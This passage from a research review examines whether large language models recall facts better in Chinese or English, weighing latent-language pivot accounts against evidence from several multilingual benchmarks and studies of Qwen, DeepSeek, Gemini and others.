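| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

All four models scored 5 to 10 points higher in Chinese. Kang and Kim conclude that a model's internal thought follows the input language and that facts are hard to reach from another language. They found the same for Korean questions, but Mistral and Llama did better in English on the Arabic ones.

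Machine translation could partly explain why models do worse in English. A translated question may give a dynasty, dish or herb a name that English sources never use. Even with a perfect translation, a model could do worse in English if most of its training text on the subject was in Chinese.

The instruction to think in Chinese recovered between 6% and 35% of the loss. The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance, because Mistral gained 1.3 points while its accuracy on the plain English questions had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across three runs. Gemini gained the most, but it wrote only 28% of its responses in English, despite being told to respond in English. Its gain is weak evidence about hidden states because it mostly reasoned in written Chinese.

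For the other three models, which kept writing in English, the instruction to think in Chinese may have worked as a hint that the question was about China. Kang and Kim also told the models to adopt the identity of a speaker of the original language, and answers to English questions often improved then too. Testing the instruction on questions unrelated to China would help. If it helped only with Chinese subjects, both explanations would remain possible. In that case, if the hint is what matters, telling the model in English that the question is about China should work equally well.

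Models don't always handle Chinese material better in Chinese. *MedFact* (2025) tests how well models find errors in Chinese medical texts. When the texts were translated into English, a score combining precision and recall rose for both models compared, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.62 to 0.67 for Gemini). English has plenty of text about medicine but much less about Chinese food culture. Both models also flagged more passages as errors in English, which led to more false alarms for Doubao.

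### Can Qwen recall in English what it read in Chinese?

Kang and Kim tested neither Qwen nor DeepSeek, and the evidence for those models is indirect. *SWORD* (2026) reports how well models judge 500 factual statements and distorted versions of them in several languages. Qwen3 did about equally well across languages, while Llama and Mistral made many more mistakes in East Asian ones. But Qwen3 may have done so by learning the same facts separately in each language, with no transfer between them.

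To measure transfer, researchers need facts that appear in only one language in a model's training data. For Qwen and DeepSeek, outsiders have to guess which facts those are. *ECLeKTic* (2025) uses Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. If a model correctly answers a question in English about a Chinese-only article, it has probably transferred the fact, although its training data could have included an English page outside Wikipedia with the same fact. Only 35 of the questions come from Mandarin articles, so a score of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

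Researchers who train their own models can control which facts a model sees in each language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model that was trained further on Persian text, altered so that the model couldn't learn the tested facts in Persian or guess them from superficial clues. Only a small fraction of the model's English knowledge was then available in Persian, mostly general facts. This is causal evidence that fluency in two languages doesn't guarantee access to the same facts in both. Qwen may do better because it learned Chinese and English together from the start. Transfer from Chinese to English may also differ from transfer from English to Persian.

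An invented example shows what each account of the latent language would predict. Suppose Qwen's training data mentions only in Chinese that a carpenter named 王木生 (Wang Musheng) built a bridge called 青石桥 (Qingshi Bridge). A user asks who built the bridge.

| Account | Question in Chinese | Question in English |
|---|---|---|
| English pivot | The model recalls an English form of the name and may fail to convert it back to 王木生 | At least as accurate, because the model doesn't need to convert the answer |
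| Chinese pivot | Accurate, with nothing to convert | The model has to turn "Qingshi" into 青石 and the answer into "Wang Musheng", and can fail at either |
| Pivot through the input language | Accurate | The model has no route to the fact |
| Language-neutral space, with or without an English lean | Accurate | Accurate if "Qingshi Bridge" leads to the same concept as 青石桥 |

Kang and Kim found better results in Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with a strict English pivot. This doesn't rule out a neutral space, because the condition in the last row is easy to fail. "Qingshi" without tone marks could mean 青石 (bluestone) or 情诗 (love poem), and the model has never seen this bridge's English name. The model could hold the fact in a form that any language can use and still not recognise what the question is about.

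Putting 青石桥 into the English question would separate these two kinds of failure. If Qwen then answered "Wang Musheng", it could already recall the fact from an English question and had failed only to recognise the bridge's English name. If it answered correctly only when the whole question was in Chinese, the language of the question would affect recall itself. For a fact that appeared only in English in Qwen's training data, the same test would use a Chinese question containing the English name.

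A model can also fail after it recalls the right answer. *Paths Not Taken* attributes 21.7% of a model's factual errors in languages other than English to this kind of failure. The right answer appears in English around layer 21, but the model then writes a wrong answer in the target language. The model did better when asked simply to translate the same words, so it seems to have a way of translating that it doesn't fully use when recalling facts. A user who asks in Chinese may therefore get a wrong answer to a question the model would answer correctly in English, whether or not the English answer is a true intermediate step.

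### Which effects need an English lean?

The few visible effects that an English lean could plausibly cause include errors in this last conversion, stray English words in a Chinese answer, and the English answers that Schut and colleagues got when a blended prompt left the language unclear. A lean doesn't have to affect which fact or opinion a model gives, because shifting every state towards English in the same way leaves the differences between meanings unchanged.

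A model would lose the distinction between an elder and a younger brother only if it passed everything through English, and merely leaning toward English would not be enough. The benefits of transfer don't depend on leaning toward one language either. A model with a shared concept space could recall the bridge's builder in English, or apply a Chinese association to a painting, regardless of which language's words lie nearest to that space. Harrasse and colleagues found shared features even in a model trained on no English.

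Many differences between Chinese and English answers can be explained without assuming that a model leans towards one language internally or represents both in a shared space. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares how DeepSeek and four Western models rate the acceptability of certain behaviour. On dilemmas involving institutions, DeepSeek was stricter than the Western models in Mandarin, with an average rating of 2.36 against 2.84. In English the gap was about half as large (2.71 against 2.94). On personal dilemmas in Mandarin, DeepSeek was more permissive than the others, though this difference nearly disappeared in a second study. The researchers think content moderation in DeepSeek's Mandarin training fits this pattern better than a general outlook absorbed from Chinese text.

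Sometimes the differences don't have a consistent direction. *SchemaGUI* (2026) reports scores for generating user interfaces from Chinese and English instructions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.3 points higher in Chinese and Qwen3.5-9B 2.4 points higher, but Qwen3.5-27B scored 2.8 points lower. DeepSeek-R1's results also varied by task. It was among the models that scored 7 to 12 points lower in Chinese on the image editor, but its score on the document editor rose from 39 in English to 75 in Chinese. A general lean towards English should have favoured English instructions more consistently, so the particular tasks and each model's training examples probably matter more.
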